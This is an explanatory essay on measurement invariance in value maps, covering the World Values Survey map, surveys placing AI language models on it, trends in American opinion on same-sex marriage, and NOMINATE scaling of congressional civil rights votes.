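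Defenders of the map reply that its critics are applying the wrong standard. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, Welzel and Inglehart (2016) argue that researchers should judge a measure mainly by whether it relates to other facts about societies as the theory predicts, and less by whether its questions correlate with one another. Welzel and co-authors argued in 2021 that the problem of non-invariance is overstated.

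Simple arithmetic suggests they have a point. In the survey data used in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026), national averages on whether homosexuality is justifiable, on a scale from 1 to 10, range from 1.12 to 9.02. An average of 1.12 is possible only if at least 88% of people answered 1, and it limits the standard deviation to about 1, compared with a maximum of 4.5 in a country whose average is in the middle of the scale. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, the question can hardly separate people by their values, so its loading in that country has to be small. An invariance test that requires equal loadings can therefore fail even if everyone understands the question in the same way.

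But this does not answer Sokolov's complaint about mixing. Suppose an index has two halves, one closely related to democracy and the other hardly related to it. The whole index will still correlate with democracy, so it passes the test of external links. Yet two countries may reach the same score through different combinations of the two halves, with quite different consequences.

The two sides are also partly addressing different questions. The map's axes come from differences between national averages, whereas the invariance tests check whether answers correlate among individuals within each country. Countries with more religious publics can be prouder of their nationality even if religion and pride are barely related within each country. The defenders' standard seems reasonable for ranking countries. But an AI system that used the axes to describe one user in Cairo or Lima would need the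 within-country relationships to hold, and the critics have the better case there.

Failure across countries at one date does not prove that the axes changed over time, but there is a hint of such change in Inglehart's own later work. A 2017 article by Inglehart, Ponarin and Inglehart, *Cultural Change, Slow and Fast*, refers in its subtitle to the "distinctive trajectory" of norms on gender equality and sexual orientation. Homosexuality is one of only five indicators on the self-expression axis. If views on it change much faster than happiness, trust and the other indicators, a country can move far to the right on the map mainly because of one question, and this would look like a general shift in self-expression values.

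### Placing AI models on the map

The simplest way to place a model on the map is to ask it the World Values Survey questions and treat its answers as a country's. Tao and colleagues did this in 2024 with five versions of OpenAI's GPT, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. According to Pourdavood's summary, they asked ten of the survey's questions and measured the distance between each model and 112 countries. All five versions' answers resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling a model to answer as a person from a particular country brought it closer to that country in 71–81% of cases, but large gaps remained, especially for poorer parts of the world.

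In June 2026 The Economist gave the questionnaire to 25 models, including American, Chinese and French ones. Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026) reports that all but one landed in the self-expression half of the map. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash were further along that axis than Sweden, the most extreme country. The exception was Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. It was more conservative and less secular than the other models, but less traditional than the countries of Latin America or Africa. None of the models reflected the values of those countries.

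According to Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence* (2026), the models answered in English, and the GPT models scored as more secular than Japan, the most secular country. The Economist took the results to mean that models hold values unlike most people's, and are often more extreme than the average respondent in every country surveyed. It suggested that subjective judgements can enter models during post-training, when developers test and adjust a model's behaviour.

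The developer's nationality was a poor predictor of a model's position on the map. Tunguz (2026), in *AI Worldviews*, an investor's commentary on the chart, notes that GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 were almost in the same place, while DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash were at opposite ends of the traditional–secular axis. This fits with *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), which compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from both countries and concluded that American values persist in the Chinese models.

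Pourdavood examined one model, Claude Sonnet 4, in more detail. Anthropic trained it partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles that the model uses to evaluate and revise its own answers. Pourdavood picked 55 survey questions on which countries disagree strongly and asked Claude each one five times. Claude's answers correlated most closely with Germany's (0.86), and the United States ranked fourteenth.

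Pourdavood then calculated the coordinate on each axis from the questions, out of the 55, that belong to it, so these coordinates are not comparable with those based on the standard ten questions.

| | Traditional–secular | Survival–self-expression |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.438 | 1.881 |
| Denmark | 0.085 | 1.869 |
| Netherlands | 0.001 | 1.769 |
| Norway | 0.038 | 1.534 |
| Germany | 0.405 | 1.298 |

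Claude scored higher on self-expression than all 90 countries, but only 0.012 higher than Denmark. Its position on the map would be ordinary for a northern European country. It is 0.35 from Denmark, which is less than the distance between Norway and Germany (0.44).

The individual answers look much stranger. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough usable repetitions, Claude's answer was outside the range of the 90 national averages. Pourdavood thinks the constitution may be responsible, because consistently applying a principle such as choosing the least discriminatory response leads to the end of the scale. That may be part of the explanation, but it can't be the whole explanation, because The Economist also found GPT, Gemini and Qwen models beyond every country on one axis or the other.

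The comparison also makes models look more alien than they are, since it sets one respondent against national averages. One question asks whether people would object to drug addicts as neighbours, scored 1 if they object and 2 if they don't. Claude did not object, so its score was above every country's average. But the average in the most tolerant country was 1.64, which means 64% of people there gave the same answer as Claude. No country, though, has a whole population that answers like this on every question.

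### Whether the human axes fit the models

An AI model's coordinates are easy to calculate, but the calculation uses factor loadings estimated from country data. It assumes that answers that correlate across countries also correlate across AI models.

For some of the ten indicators, it is hard to see why they would correlate in language models as they do across countries. Countries with stronger self-expression values are happier on average, and Inglehart attributes both to security. A language model had no childhood in which to experience security, has no nationality to be proud of, and has presumably never signed a petition. *Faithful or evasive?*, a study of how Chinese and American models translate official Chinese texts, repeats a warning from earlier work that using human scales on AI without checking measurement invariance risks an "ontological error".

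Models learn from human text, so they may well absorb the correlations between people's values. When Dang and colleagues moved a model along one of the map's axes, it also shifted along the other, much as the human data would predict. This is some evidence that the axes correspond to something inside a model, although it concerns changes within a model, not differences between models.

Those differences seem to be only partly visible on the map. Pourdavood repeated the survey with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that the two models' answers correlated at 0.96. They differed mainly in whether they would answer. Sonnet refused at least once on 13 of the 55 questions and Haiku on 4. Removing the instruction to complete a survey raised Sonnet's refusals from 15% of responses to 44%, but the answers it still gave hardly changed. No position on the map can represent a refusal, so plotting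 only the answers omits the largest difference between these two models.

The language of the questions may also affect where a model appears on the map. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu put 260 World Values Survey questions to GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered by language more than by model. The Economist's chart relies on answers in English, so the same models might be arranged differently in Chinese. Telling a model where the user lives has less effect, at least on Claude. When Pourdavood added a sentence naming the user's country to requests for advice, the position implied by the advice stayed the same in three-quarters of the comparisons.

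To settle directly whether the map summarizes how models differ, researchers could give many models the full questionnaire in several languages, fit new axes to their answers, and measure the angle between the new plane and the map's. A small angle would mean that the map is a fair summary. Twenty-five models are rather few for this, and models from the same developer, or trained on largely the same text, are not independent data points. A larger sample is feasible because models are much cheaper to survey than countries.

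Welzel and Inglehart defend the map by its links to wealth and democracy. The nearest equivalent for a model, which could serve as a second check, is whether its coordinates predict how it treats its users. Two models far apart on the traditional–secular axis should give noticeably different advice to, say, a father whose son has just come out as gay. If they give the same advice, a prospective user learns very little from the distance between them on the map.

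## American public opinion since 1972: views shift while issues become linked

Most countries keep their places on the World Values Survey map for decades, but opinion on a single question can change much faster. In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, the share who agreed that same-sex couples should have the right to marry rose from 11.8% in 1988 to 67.5% in 2022. Rosenfeld (2023), in *An Addendum about unintentional GSS wording changes*, puts the rise at 1.67 percentage points a year. The average change across 504 attitudes in the same survey was 0.34 points a year.

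Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that support in its polls for legal recognition of same-sex marriage grew from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022 and 2023, then slipped to 65% by May 2026. The figures by party, from Gallup and Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026), show two different kinds of change.

| Support for same-sex marriage | 2004 | 2022 | 2026 |
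|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 54% | 87% | 87% |
| Republicans | 22% | 55% | 37% |
| Gap | 32 points | 32 points | 50 points |

Between 2004 and 2022, support for same-sex marriage rose by 33 points in both parties, one of the clearest cases of movement in survey data. ABC News' *How US adults' views on same-sex marriage have changed* (2025) puts support in 2015 at about three-quarters of Democrats and a third of Republicans, so Democrats' support rose earlier than Republicans' did. After 2022, support held steady among Democrats and fell by 18 points among Republicans, so views on it became much more closely tied to party. Some of that fall may reflect a change in who calls themselves a Republican, because Gallup interviews different people each year.

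It is less clear which axis people moved along. In Rosenfeld's figures, six questions on gay rights changed by an average of 40 points, and ten questions on abortion by only 5. If both sets measured a single axis of moral traditionalism, a shift big enough to explain the change on gay rights should also have moved the abortion answers, unless the abortion questions had very small loadings on that axis. People probably moved along a narrower axis of attitudes to gay people. An analyst who kept only the broad moral axis would find that people at the same position on it had become more likely to agree with the gay rights questions, which is a failure of scalar invariance.

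### A missing word

Tracking even a simple shift in opinion requires asking the same question each time. From 2006 to 2018, the General Social Survey accidentally left out the word "should" and asked people whether they agreed that same-sex couples have the right to marry. This is partly a question about the law, so a supporter of same-sex marriage could truthfully disagree in 2006, when most states didn't allow it, and an opponent could truthfully agree after the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide in 2015.

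Measured support rose by 2.68 points a year under the faulty wording. The survey's documentation listed both versions as one question, so Rosenfeld had earlier combined them and calculated a rise of 1.88 points a year instead of 1.67. When the survey restored the original wording in 2021, support appeared to drop from 67.6% to 64.4%. But the survey had also replaced most face-to-face interviews with online and telephone ones because of the pandemic, so nobody can say how much of the drop came from the wording.

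Switching between polls causes a similar problem. An Economist/YouGov poll in July 2026 found 54% support for same-sex marriage, according to Christian Today's *Poll shows drop in support for same-sex marriage in the US*, 11 points below Gallup's figure from May. Both polls found 32% opposed, and almost all of the difference came from people who told YouGov they were "not sure". Splicing the two series together would make it look as if support had dropped sharply between May and July.

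### Changed minds and new generations

*Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) separates the effect of people changing their minds from the effect of younger generations replacing older ones on answers to an older question: whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are wrong. The share answering "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018.

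They fitted an equation that predicts each person's answer $y$ from the year of the survey and the person's year of birth:

$$y=a+b_1(\text{survey year})+b_2(\text{birth year})+e$$

Multiplying $b_1$ by the number of years that passed gives the change among people born at the same time, which the method treats as people changing their minds. Multiplying $b_2$ by the change in the average respondent's birth year gives the contribution of generational replacement. Over the whole period, changed minds contributed 27.2 points and replacement 17.4. (These do not add up exactly to the observed rise, because the equation assumes straight-line trends.) The balance shifted a great deal along the way:

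| Period | Changed minds | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 points | +4.8 points |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 points | +4.9 points |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 points | +8.2 points |

Opinion looked almost static in the first period only because the two processes cancelled out. Replacement never added much more than half a point a year, so it could not have produced the rise in support for same-sex marriage by itself. In *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, Lee and Mutz (2018) used a survey that reinterviewed the same Americans between 2008 and 2016. They also consider the change too fast for replacement to be the only cause.

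The equation cannot separate the effects of ageing from the other two, but there is simpler evidence that many people changed their minds. The Society Pages reports that support for same-sex marriage among Americans born between 1928 and 1945 rose from 17% in 2003 to 31% in 2013. Later births could not add to this group, and deaths alone are unlikely to explain a near doubling. About a third of the people who told pollsters in 2013 that they had changed their minds gave knowing someone gay as the reason.

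Public opinion can move because people change their minds or because younger generations replace older ones. People who have changed their minds can change them back, as some Republicans seem to have done on same-sex marriage since 2022. Generational replacement may now be raising support within the party while changes of mind lower it. In 2025, according to ABC News, about 60% of Republicans under 50 supported same-sex marriage, compared with 36% of those over 50.

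### Party labels and opinions

In 1988 similar shares of Democrats and Republicans opposed same-sex marriage, but in 2026 the parties were 50 points apart. Across the rest of American opinion, did people's views on different issues become linked to one another, or did people with given views just move to the party that matched them?

Suppose 100 voters have left- or right-wing views on economics and on culture, with 25 voters in each of the four combinations. At first, each group splits evenly between the two parties. Later, everyone who is left-wing on both subjects becomes a Democrat and everyone who is right-wing on both becomes a Republican, while the mixed groups stay evenly split. The correlation between party and each issue rises from 0 to 0.5, but the correlation between the two issues is still 0 because nobody has changed an opinion. This is party sorting, and it does not change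 the axes of opinion. Issue alignment requires the mixed groups to shrink, and it can rotate the leading axis.

(Sorting can only go so far by itself. Once two issues each have a correlation above about 0.71 with party, they must also be correlated with each other.)

Baldassarri and Gelman (2008), in *Partisans without Constraint*, looked for both kinds of change in the American National Election Studies, a series of academic surveys conducted around elections. They coded the answers to 47 questions asked between 1972 and 2004 on a scale from liberal to conservative. The questions covered economics, civil rights, morality, and security and foreign policy. For each year, they calculated how strongly answers to each question correlated with party identification and with answers to each of the other questions.

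They then fitted a trend for every question or pair,

$$r_{it}=a_i+b_it+e_{it}$$

where $r_{it}$ is the correlation for question or pair $i$ in year $t$, $a_i$ is its typical level and $b_i$ is its change per decade. A multilevel model estimated all the trends together, so that a pair of questions asked in only a few years would not produce a wild estimate.

| | Average correlation | Change per decade |
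|---|---|---|
| Issue with party | 0.17 | +0.05 |
| Issue with issue | 0.15 | +0.02 |

Opinions on moral issues had almost no correlation with party in the early 1970s, but that correlation then rose by 0.08 a decade. Their correlations with opinions on other issues grew no faster than average. Baldassarri and Gelman concluded that the parties had moved apart and voters had re-sorted themselves between the parties, mostly without changing how they combined their opinions. Even in 2004, only 15% of Republicans called themselves conservative and held the conservative position on all three of abortion, affirmative action and health insurance.

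Some of the growing correlation between party and views on moral issues could be a side effect of those views shifting. When only 12% of people support something, a yes-or-no question about it can have a correlation of at most 0.37 with a party label that divides people evenly. That maximum rises toward 1 as support approaches half, so an issue can become more partisan partly because opinion on it is more evenly divided.

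A more serious worry is that correlations between single survey questions are low partly because single answers are noisy. Baldassarri and Gelman acknowledge in a footnote that averaging several questions on each subject raises the correlation between subjects. If questions on the same subject have an average correlation of $w$, and questions on different subjects $b$, the correlation between two averages of $n$ questions each is

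$$r_n=\frac{nb}{1+(n-1)w}$$

Their estimates are about 0.23 for $w$ and 0.12 for $b$, both growing by 0.02 a decade. If those are the values for the middle of the period, the correlation between two ten-question averages rose from about 0.32 in 1972 to 0.45 in 2004, a larger increase than in the correlations between single questions.

A rise in the correlation between economic and cultural views from 0.32 to 0.45 still would not have turned the axes very far. In the constructed electorate, where economic views vary much more than cultural ones, it turns the leading axis by about 4 degrees. If the two varied equally, the axis would not turn at all, but it would account for 73% of the differences instead of 66%. So the original conclusion holds up reasonably well for the period before 2004.

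### After 2004

The sociologists Austin Kozlowski and James Murphy extended the analysis to the elections of 2008, 2012 and 2016. In an interview published as *The American Public's Growing Ideological Sophistication* (Grossmann 2019), Kozlowski said that the correlation between issues and party grew even faster than before, and that this time the correlations between issues also rose sharply. These fell slightly in 2008, if they changed at all, and made their largest jump in 2012. That was too early for Donald Trump's presidential campaigns to have caused it, and Kozlowski suggests that online news and the growing choice of cable channels may have contributed.

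Baldassarri and Gelman found that before 2004, alignment on civil rights and moral issues grew among the richest third of Americans but very little among the poorest third. Kozlowski and Murphy found that alignment later spread to people with less education and less interest in politics. Moral issues accounted for most of the earlier growth, and economics and civil rights for most of the later growth. A single leading axis for the whole country would hide that some groups' opinions became linked years before others'.

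This is good evidence that opinions themselves became more correlated after 2004, but it does not show how far the leading axis turned. If the correlations between all pairs of issues rise by a similar amount, the old axis mostly gets stronger. The axis turns when some issues join it faster than others, and an average over all pairs cannot show that. The later growth in economics and civil rights suggests some turning, but measuring it would require each issue's loading on the axis at each date.

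### Which questions the surveys kept

The surveys have changed their questions over the years. One way researchers have handled this is to follow each correlation only over the years in which the survey included the relevant questions, as Baldassarri and Gelman and later Kozlowski and Murphy did. This uses almost all the data and prevents newly added, more divisive questions from raising the trend simply by entering the average. But if a question was first asked in 2012, this method cannot show how opinion on that issue related to anything else in the 1970s.

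The alternative is to keep only the questions that appear in every survey. *Charting multidimensional ideological polarization across demographic groups in the United States* does this for the election studies of 1992, 2000, 2008, 2016 and 2020. It started with 99 suitable questions. Only 41 appeared in all five surveys, and removing those that too many people had skipped left 29. None of the 29 is about abortion, immigration or same-sex marriage. Seven compare black and white Americans or concern the position of black Americans.

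On a two-dimensional map of all 11,614 respondents, people with similar answers are close together. Every year shares the same map, so any change in opinion can only appear as movement across it. Democrats and Republicans drifted apart between 1992 and 2020, and after 2010 some Democrats moved into a region that had been nearly empty. Democrats' answers shifted most on whether black Americans should work their way up without special favours. Their average agreement fell from 0.66 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

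The finding depends on which questions are included. On the 11 questions about policy, such as spending on schools or welfare, the parties still moved apart, but the new group of Democrats hardly showed up. It appeared mainly in the other 18 questions, on topics such as race, religion and raising children. A survey that dropped its questions on racial attitudes in the 1990s would have missed most of this change.

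The researchers also conclude that party sorting declined after 2010, because Democrats became more spread out on the map. This may be compatible with Kozlowski and Murphy's result, despite appearing to contradict it, because people can spread out on a map when their opinions become more consistent. If four issues each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of $r$ with one another, a person's average position has a variance of $(1+3r)/4$. When $r$ rises from 0 to 0.5, the standard deviation of that average rises from 0.50 to 0.79, even though opinion on each issue is as divided as before. A two-dimensional map of 29 questions behaves somewhat like such an average, and most groups on it, not only Democrats, became more dispersed in 2016 and 2020.

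Comparing fewer surveys at a time recovers some of the lost questions. The 1992 and 2000 surveys share 58 of the 99 questions, and the 2016 and 2020 surveys share 53. An analyst could link neighbouring surveys in a chain and use more questions at each step, but small errors in aligning the axes would add up along the chain.

*Charting multidimensional ideological polarization across demographic groups in the United States* names transgender rights as an important omission from its 29 questions. When Gallup first asked in 2021 whether changing one's gender is morally acceptable, 67% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans said yes. By 2026, 60% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans did. The parties were already 45 points apart in the first poll, so Gallup's data cannot show whether they split gradually or all at once, or which older disagreements the issue was linked to at the start.

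## The United States Congress: a civil rights dimension appears and is absorbed

When Gallup first asked about changing gender in 2021, the parties were already far apart. Members of Congress, by contrast, have cast recorded votes since 1789, so researchers can follow a disagreement from when it divided members of the same party to when it became part of ordinary party conflict. The disagreement over the rights of black Americans is probably the best example.

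Most of this research relies on NOMINATE, a method the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed in the 1980s. It uses only yea and nay votes to place every member of Congress on a map with one or two axes.

### How votes become positions

NOMINATE treats each vote as a choice between two points on the map, one for the outcome if the bill passes and one for the outcome if it fails. Each legislator has an ideal point and usually votes for the outcome closer to it. *NOMINATE and American Political Development* (Everson, Valelly and colleagues, 2016) explains this with a legislature of three people who vote twice. A votes yea both times, B votes yea and then nay, and C votes nay both times. They naturally fall on a line with A at one end, C at the other and B in between.

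To get numbers, the method needs a formula for the probability of a yea. Leaving out the weights that the full version gives to each axis, it is

$$P(\text{yea})=\Phi\left(\beta e^{-d_y^2/2}-\beta e^{-d_n^2/2}\right)$$

where $d_y$ and $d_n$ are the distances from the legislator's ideal point to the yea and nay outcomes, $\beta$ sets how reliably legislators choose the closer one, and $\Phi$ turns the difference into a probability. A legislator exactly halfway between the outcomes is equally likely to vote either way. This halfway point is the vote's midpoint. On a map with two axes it becomes a cutting line, with the likely yeas on one side and the likely nays on the other.

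Everson and colleagues set $\beta$ to 5. They put the yea and nay outcomes at 0.3 and 0.7 for the first vote, and at −0.3 and −0.1 for the second. A legislator at −1 then has an 83% chance of voting yea on the first vote and a 72% chance on the second, and so a 60% chance of producing A's record. A legislator at +1 would have a 5% chance. The positions that make the observed votes most likely are close to −1 for A, near the middle for B and close to 1 for C.

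In a real Congress, nobody knows where the outcomes are either. The computer starts with a guess, finds the best ideal points given that guess, re-estimates the outcomes from those ideal points, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. It leaves out votes in which the minority was smaller than 2.5%, because such lopsided votes provide little information about how members differ.

Across American history, one axis correctly classifies about 83% of individual votes and two axes about 85%. A third adds almost nothing.

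Scaling a single Congress does not show how it compares with the next one. DW-NOMINATE, the dynamic version, in effect uses people as anchors. Suppose that 80 senators serve in two neighbouring Congresses. If their views hardly changed, the analyst can line up the two maps so that those 80 are in nearly the same places on both, and then read off where the newcomers are. Overlapping careers connect the Congress of 1879 with today's, although nobody served in both. (Members from before and after the Civil War are on separate scales.)

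The anchors can drift a little. Members who served in only a few Congresses have one position for their whole career, and the others can move along a straight line over time. Clinton, Katznelson and Lapinski, in *Where Measures Meet History*, object that this forces every change to be steady and lasting, which is a strange assumption for the years of the Great Depression and the Second World War. Caughey and Schickler (2016), in *Substance and Change in Congressional Ideology*, found that a more flexible model, in which a member's position in one Congress is only a starting estimate for the next, fitted the southern Democrats of the New Deal era better. For instance, a straight line probably fits Theodore Bilbo of Mississippi quite badly.

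### A second axis for what divided the parties internally

The first axis separates the two parties. Poole and Rosenthal describe it as running from strong loyalty to one party, through weak loyalty to either, to strong loyalty to the other. They found that the votes loading heavily on it mostly concerned the government's role in the economy, so they interpret it as a left–right axis.

The second axis accounts for votes that the first predicts badly, typically because a party split by region. According to *The Polarization of the Congressional Parties* (2015), from Voteview, the website that publishes the scores, this axis was first about slavery, then about whether silver as well as gold should back the currency, and after 1937 about civil rights. Voteview's *About the project* adds nativism and lifestyle issues.

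House votes on Social Security and lynching in the 1930s split members differently on the map. *NOMINATE and American Political History*, an earlier version of the same primer by Everson, Valelly and Wiseman, plots a 1935 vote on the rules for debating Social Security. The cutting line is almost vertical, so the vote split members along the first axis. In April 1937 Howard Smith of Virginia tried to weaken an anti-lynching bill by removing the fines on counties where lynchings took place. The cutting line for the vote on his proposal is much flatter, with almost all the southern Democrats above it and many members of both parties below.

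The third vote, in December 1937, was on sending a labour standards bill back to committee. The cutting line was noticeably tilted, even though working hours and wages sound like a first-axis subject. Southern members had started to worry that labour laws would disrupt a low-wage economy that depended on racial segregation, so their votes on some economic questions came to depend on their views about race.

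Clinton and colleagues sorted House votes by whether southern Democrats voted like northern Democrats, like Republicans, like both or like neither. They define the South as the seventeen states that required segregation by law.

| Southern Democrats voted like | 1933–34 | 1937–38 | 1943–44 | 1951–52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Democrats only | 73% | 67% | 39% | 37% |
| Republicans only | 2% | 4% | 17% | 24% |
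| Neither | 4% | 4% | 6% | 13% |
| Both | 22% | 24% | 37% | 26% |

After Congress passed its major civil rights laws in 1964, 1965 and 1968, the second axis slowly lost importance. According to Voteview, this happened because racial questions became questions of redistribution, such as welfare, Medicaid and subsidised housing, on which members divide along the ordinary left–right axis. The old split between northern and southern Democrats also largely disappeared. By 2013–14 a single axis accounted for about 93% of voting choices in both chambers.

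That figure sounds slightly better than it is, because many votes are easy to guess. If the average vote splits 65 to 35, guessing that every member votes with the majority is right 65% of the time. An axis that gets 83% right still removes about half of the remaining errors, and one that gets 93% right removes 80%.

The 93% is also more than a decade old. *Polarization in Congress* (Lewis, 2026) updates the data on party averages, moderates and overlap between the parties, but gives no new figure for the share of votes one axis explains. There is little sign of a second axis returning, though. In 2025, Senate Republicans voted together an average of 96% of the time on votes that divided the parties, one point below their record, according to Roll Call.

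### When the party line was not the ideological line

For a decade starting in 1925, the parties in the Senate differed on both axes. Caughey and Schickler note that the cutting lines of party-line votes ran at 45 degrees to the first axis, instead of perpendicular to it as they normally would.

Polarisation is usually measured as the gap between the parties on the first axis. If the parties are a distance $D$ apart along a 45-degree diagonal, that gap is only $0.71D$. A move from the first axis to the diagonal would therefore shrink measured polarisation by almost 30%, even if the parties stayed equally far apart.

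It is unclear whether either axis captured what people in the 1920s thought they were arguing about. An important ideological dispute was between progressives and conservatives, and both parties had many of each. Progressives wanted tighter regulation of railways, higher taxes on inheritances and a constitutional amendment on child labour. The Conference for Progressive Political Action, a coalition of unions and reformers, kept a scorecard of senators' votes.

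Caughey and Schickler took 75 votes from this scorecard, estimated senators' positions from those votes alone, and compared the results with NOMINATE. NOMINATE's first axis explained 64% of the variance in the Progressive scores, and both axes together explained 76%. The two axes explained 69% of the variance among Republicans but only 36% among Democrats.

Some of the shortfall must be noise, since 75 votes is a small sample and differences within a party are usually harder to predict than differences across the whole chamber. But 36% is low enough to suggest that NOMINATE was mostly ranking Democrats by something other than progressivism. John Nance Garner, a Texan who later became Speaker, is a similar example from the House. His score placed him at the far left of the Democrats, further left than some well-known liberals. Yet in 1921 he had supported the tax plan of Andrew Mellon, the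 Republican Treasury Secretary, and on taxation he was well to the right of the progressive Democrats.

The groups that compile scorecards choose votes that divide members sharply, which is known to make politicians look more extreme than they are. That bias can't easily explain this result, because the parties overlapped on the Progressive scorecard and overlapped even more on similar lists of votes from the American Federation of Labor and the farm bloc.

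### John Lewis and the vote of 1877

If an axis keeps its meaning, a member's position on it should indicate how that member would have voted in another era. Bateman, Clinton and Lapinski (2016), in *A House Divided?*, tested whether this holds for DW-NOMINATE, using two House votes on easily understood questions. In 1877 the House voted on whether to stop the federal government from using the army to keep the peace at polling places, which then meant protecting black voters in the South. In 1922 it voted on a bill against lynching.

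Both cutting lines are nearly vertical, and Democrats, on the left of the map, voted against civil rights both times. The model therefore predicts the same of any later member with a score on the left. It predicts that John Lewis, the civil rights leader who represented Georgia in Congress from 1987, would have voted to keep the army away from the polls, as would Adam Clayton Powell, the black congressman from Harlem. It also predicts that Newt Gingrich and Tom DeLay would have defended black voting rights.

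Nobody believes this, but researchers compare scores across eras all the time, and those comparisons make sense only if predictions like these are at least plausible. Poole and Rosenthal themselves once wrote that Jesse Helms was more conservative than Robert Taft, who died twenty years before Helms entered the Senate.

Bateman and colleagues then tried using only civil rights votes. They fitted a single axis to those votes from 1877 to 2009, giving each member one fixed position. This put the parties in the right order, with Republicans beginning as the more liberal party on race and becoming the more conservative one.

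The distances between them were still hard to believe. The parties appeared to be as far apart on civil rights in 2009 as in 1877, and the typical Republican of 2009 appeared to hold the same position as the typical southern Democrat of the years after Reconstruction.

### A shift that the votes cannot reveal

These models can't detect a change that all members share, which is the simplest form of the identification problem. Suppose that every member of a House moves half a point to the right between two elections and that nobody retires. Liberal bills now get fewer votes than before. But each bill is new, and the analyst has no independent knowledge of where it lies on the axis. The votes would look the same if the members had stayed put and the bills had been half a point further left, so the models leave the members where they were and move the bills instead.

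If only some members move, the estimates show the movement but distort it. Suppose 40 of 100 members move one point to the right and the other 60 don't move. If the analyst sets the average to zero each time, the 40 appear to have moved 0.6 to the right and the 60 appear to have moved 0.4 to the left. Caughey and Schickler point out that their own flexible model shares this weakness with DW-NOMINATE.

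Voting rights show how a changing status quo affects comparisons over long periods. Congress passed laws protecting black voters in 1957 and 1960, then the much stronger Voting Rights Act in 1965, which it renewed or extended in 1970, 1975, 1982 and 2006. Each law became the starting point for the next debate. On a scale where lower numbers are more liberal, if policy starts at 0 and a bill would move it to −1, the midpoint between the two is −0.5. Once that bill is law, a second bill that would move policy to −3 has a midpoint of −2. The midpoints should therefore have become more liberal from 1957 to 1982, then stayed roughly level until 2006, when Congress mainly kept existing law.

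Instead, the estimated midpoints drifted in the conservative direction. Taken literally, they suggest that racial policy was more conservative in 2006 than in 1957.

This happened because the votes became more lopsided. In 2006 the House renewed the Voting Rights Act by 390 to 33. If members are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and their positions don't change, the model can produce 92% support only by putting the midpoint at about 0.84, far out on the conservative side. A historian would say that most of the House had come to accept the law. The model cannot represent that, because the whole membership would have to shift.

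Members who opposed later civil rights bills also get scores like those of people who opposed the laws of the 1950s. One example is a Republican senator who voted against the Civil Rights Act of 1990, which dealt with the burden of proof in employment discrimination. Nobody proposed repealing the earlier laws, so there was no vote on which the two groups could have differed.

### Linking the laws

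Bateman and colleagues corrected this by adding votes that members never cast but probably would have. A member who voted for the Voting Rights Act of 1965 would presumably have voted for the much weaker law of 1957, so they entered a yea for 1957. They extended these links back to 1890, when Congress considered a bill for federal supervision of elections. The linked votes serve as anchors because they give members from different eras positions on the same proposal.

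They used the method only for votes on final passage of laws that dealt with the same basic issue. They did not count support for the Voting Rights Act as support for the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which was more about discrimination in commerce. They inferred that someone who opposed the 1957 law would have opposed the stronger 1965 law, but not the reverse, because someone who opposed the 1965 law might have accepted the weaker one. Duncan Hunter, a California Republican who served from 1981 to 2009, cast 72 votes on civil rights, and the method added another 22.

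Imputing votes restricts the model less than forcing the midpoints into the right order, because the model can treat an imputed vote as an error if it fits badly with the member's other votes. Bateman and colleagues got similar results when they constrained the midpoints instead, and also when they gave each possible imputation only a one-in-four chance of entering the data.

With these links, the party medians are at about −0.5 and 0.75 in 1877, and at −0.5 and 0.0 in 2009. The parties were therefore 40% as far apart in 2009 as in 1877, and they disagreed only within what had once been the liberal half of the scale. The gap had still grown since the 1970s. In 2006, for example, conservatives proposed amendments to change the Voting Rights Act's rules for which places it covered and to end its requirement for bilingual ballots. The amendments lost by 318 to 96 and 238 to 185, much closer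 votes than the one on the act itself.

Some members served long enough to vote on several of the linked laws, so their real votes can be compared with the ones the method would have imputed. The two differed in 358 of 4,166 cases, or about 9%. Bateman and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to long-serving members who changed their minds.

The check is reassuring, but it covers only people who were in Congress for both votes. The harder cases are members like Hunter, for whom the method fills in votes on laws from before their time. A vote to renew a popular law may not reveal much about whether the member would have created it. In 1935, for example, a majority of House Republicans supported an attempt to strike the pension system from the Social Security bill. Four years later the House expanded pensions by 361 votes to 2. Some of the same Republicans probably voted to strike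 pensions in 1935 and to expand them in 1939, and an analyst who saw only the later vote would have imputed the wrong earlier one.

So the figure of 40% may be too low. Imputed votes create a bias in the other direction, because they make members' records look more consistent, which tends to push the estimates further apart. It seems safe to conclude that the gap on civil rights is smaller than in 1877 and that the debate has shifted in a liberal direction, but the exact number is much less certain.

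### What the scores measure well

Defenders of NOMINATE can accept most of this. Everson and colleagues stress that the scores "are not true values of anything real", only estimates within a probability model. Nolan McCarty, who has worked on NOMINATE with its inventors, warns that being liberal meant something different in 1939, 1959 and 2009, so readers must interpret scores in light of each era's debates. Within those limits, the scores reduce thousands of votes to one or two numbers per member and still predict most of their votes.

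NOMINATE scores also agree closely with rival scores, so the debate over whether to use NOMINATE at all has died down. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the rival models use the same yea and nay votes. Bateman and colleagues used one of these models for their civil rights axis and ran into the same problems as a result.

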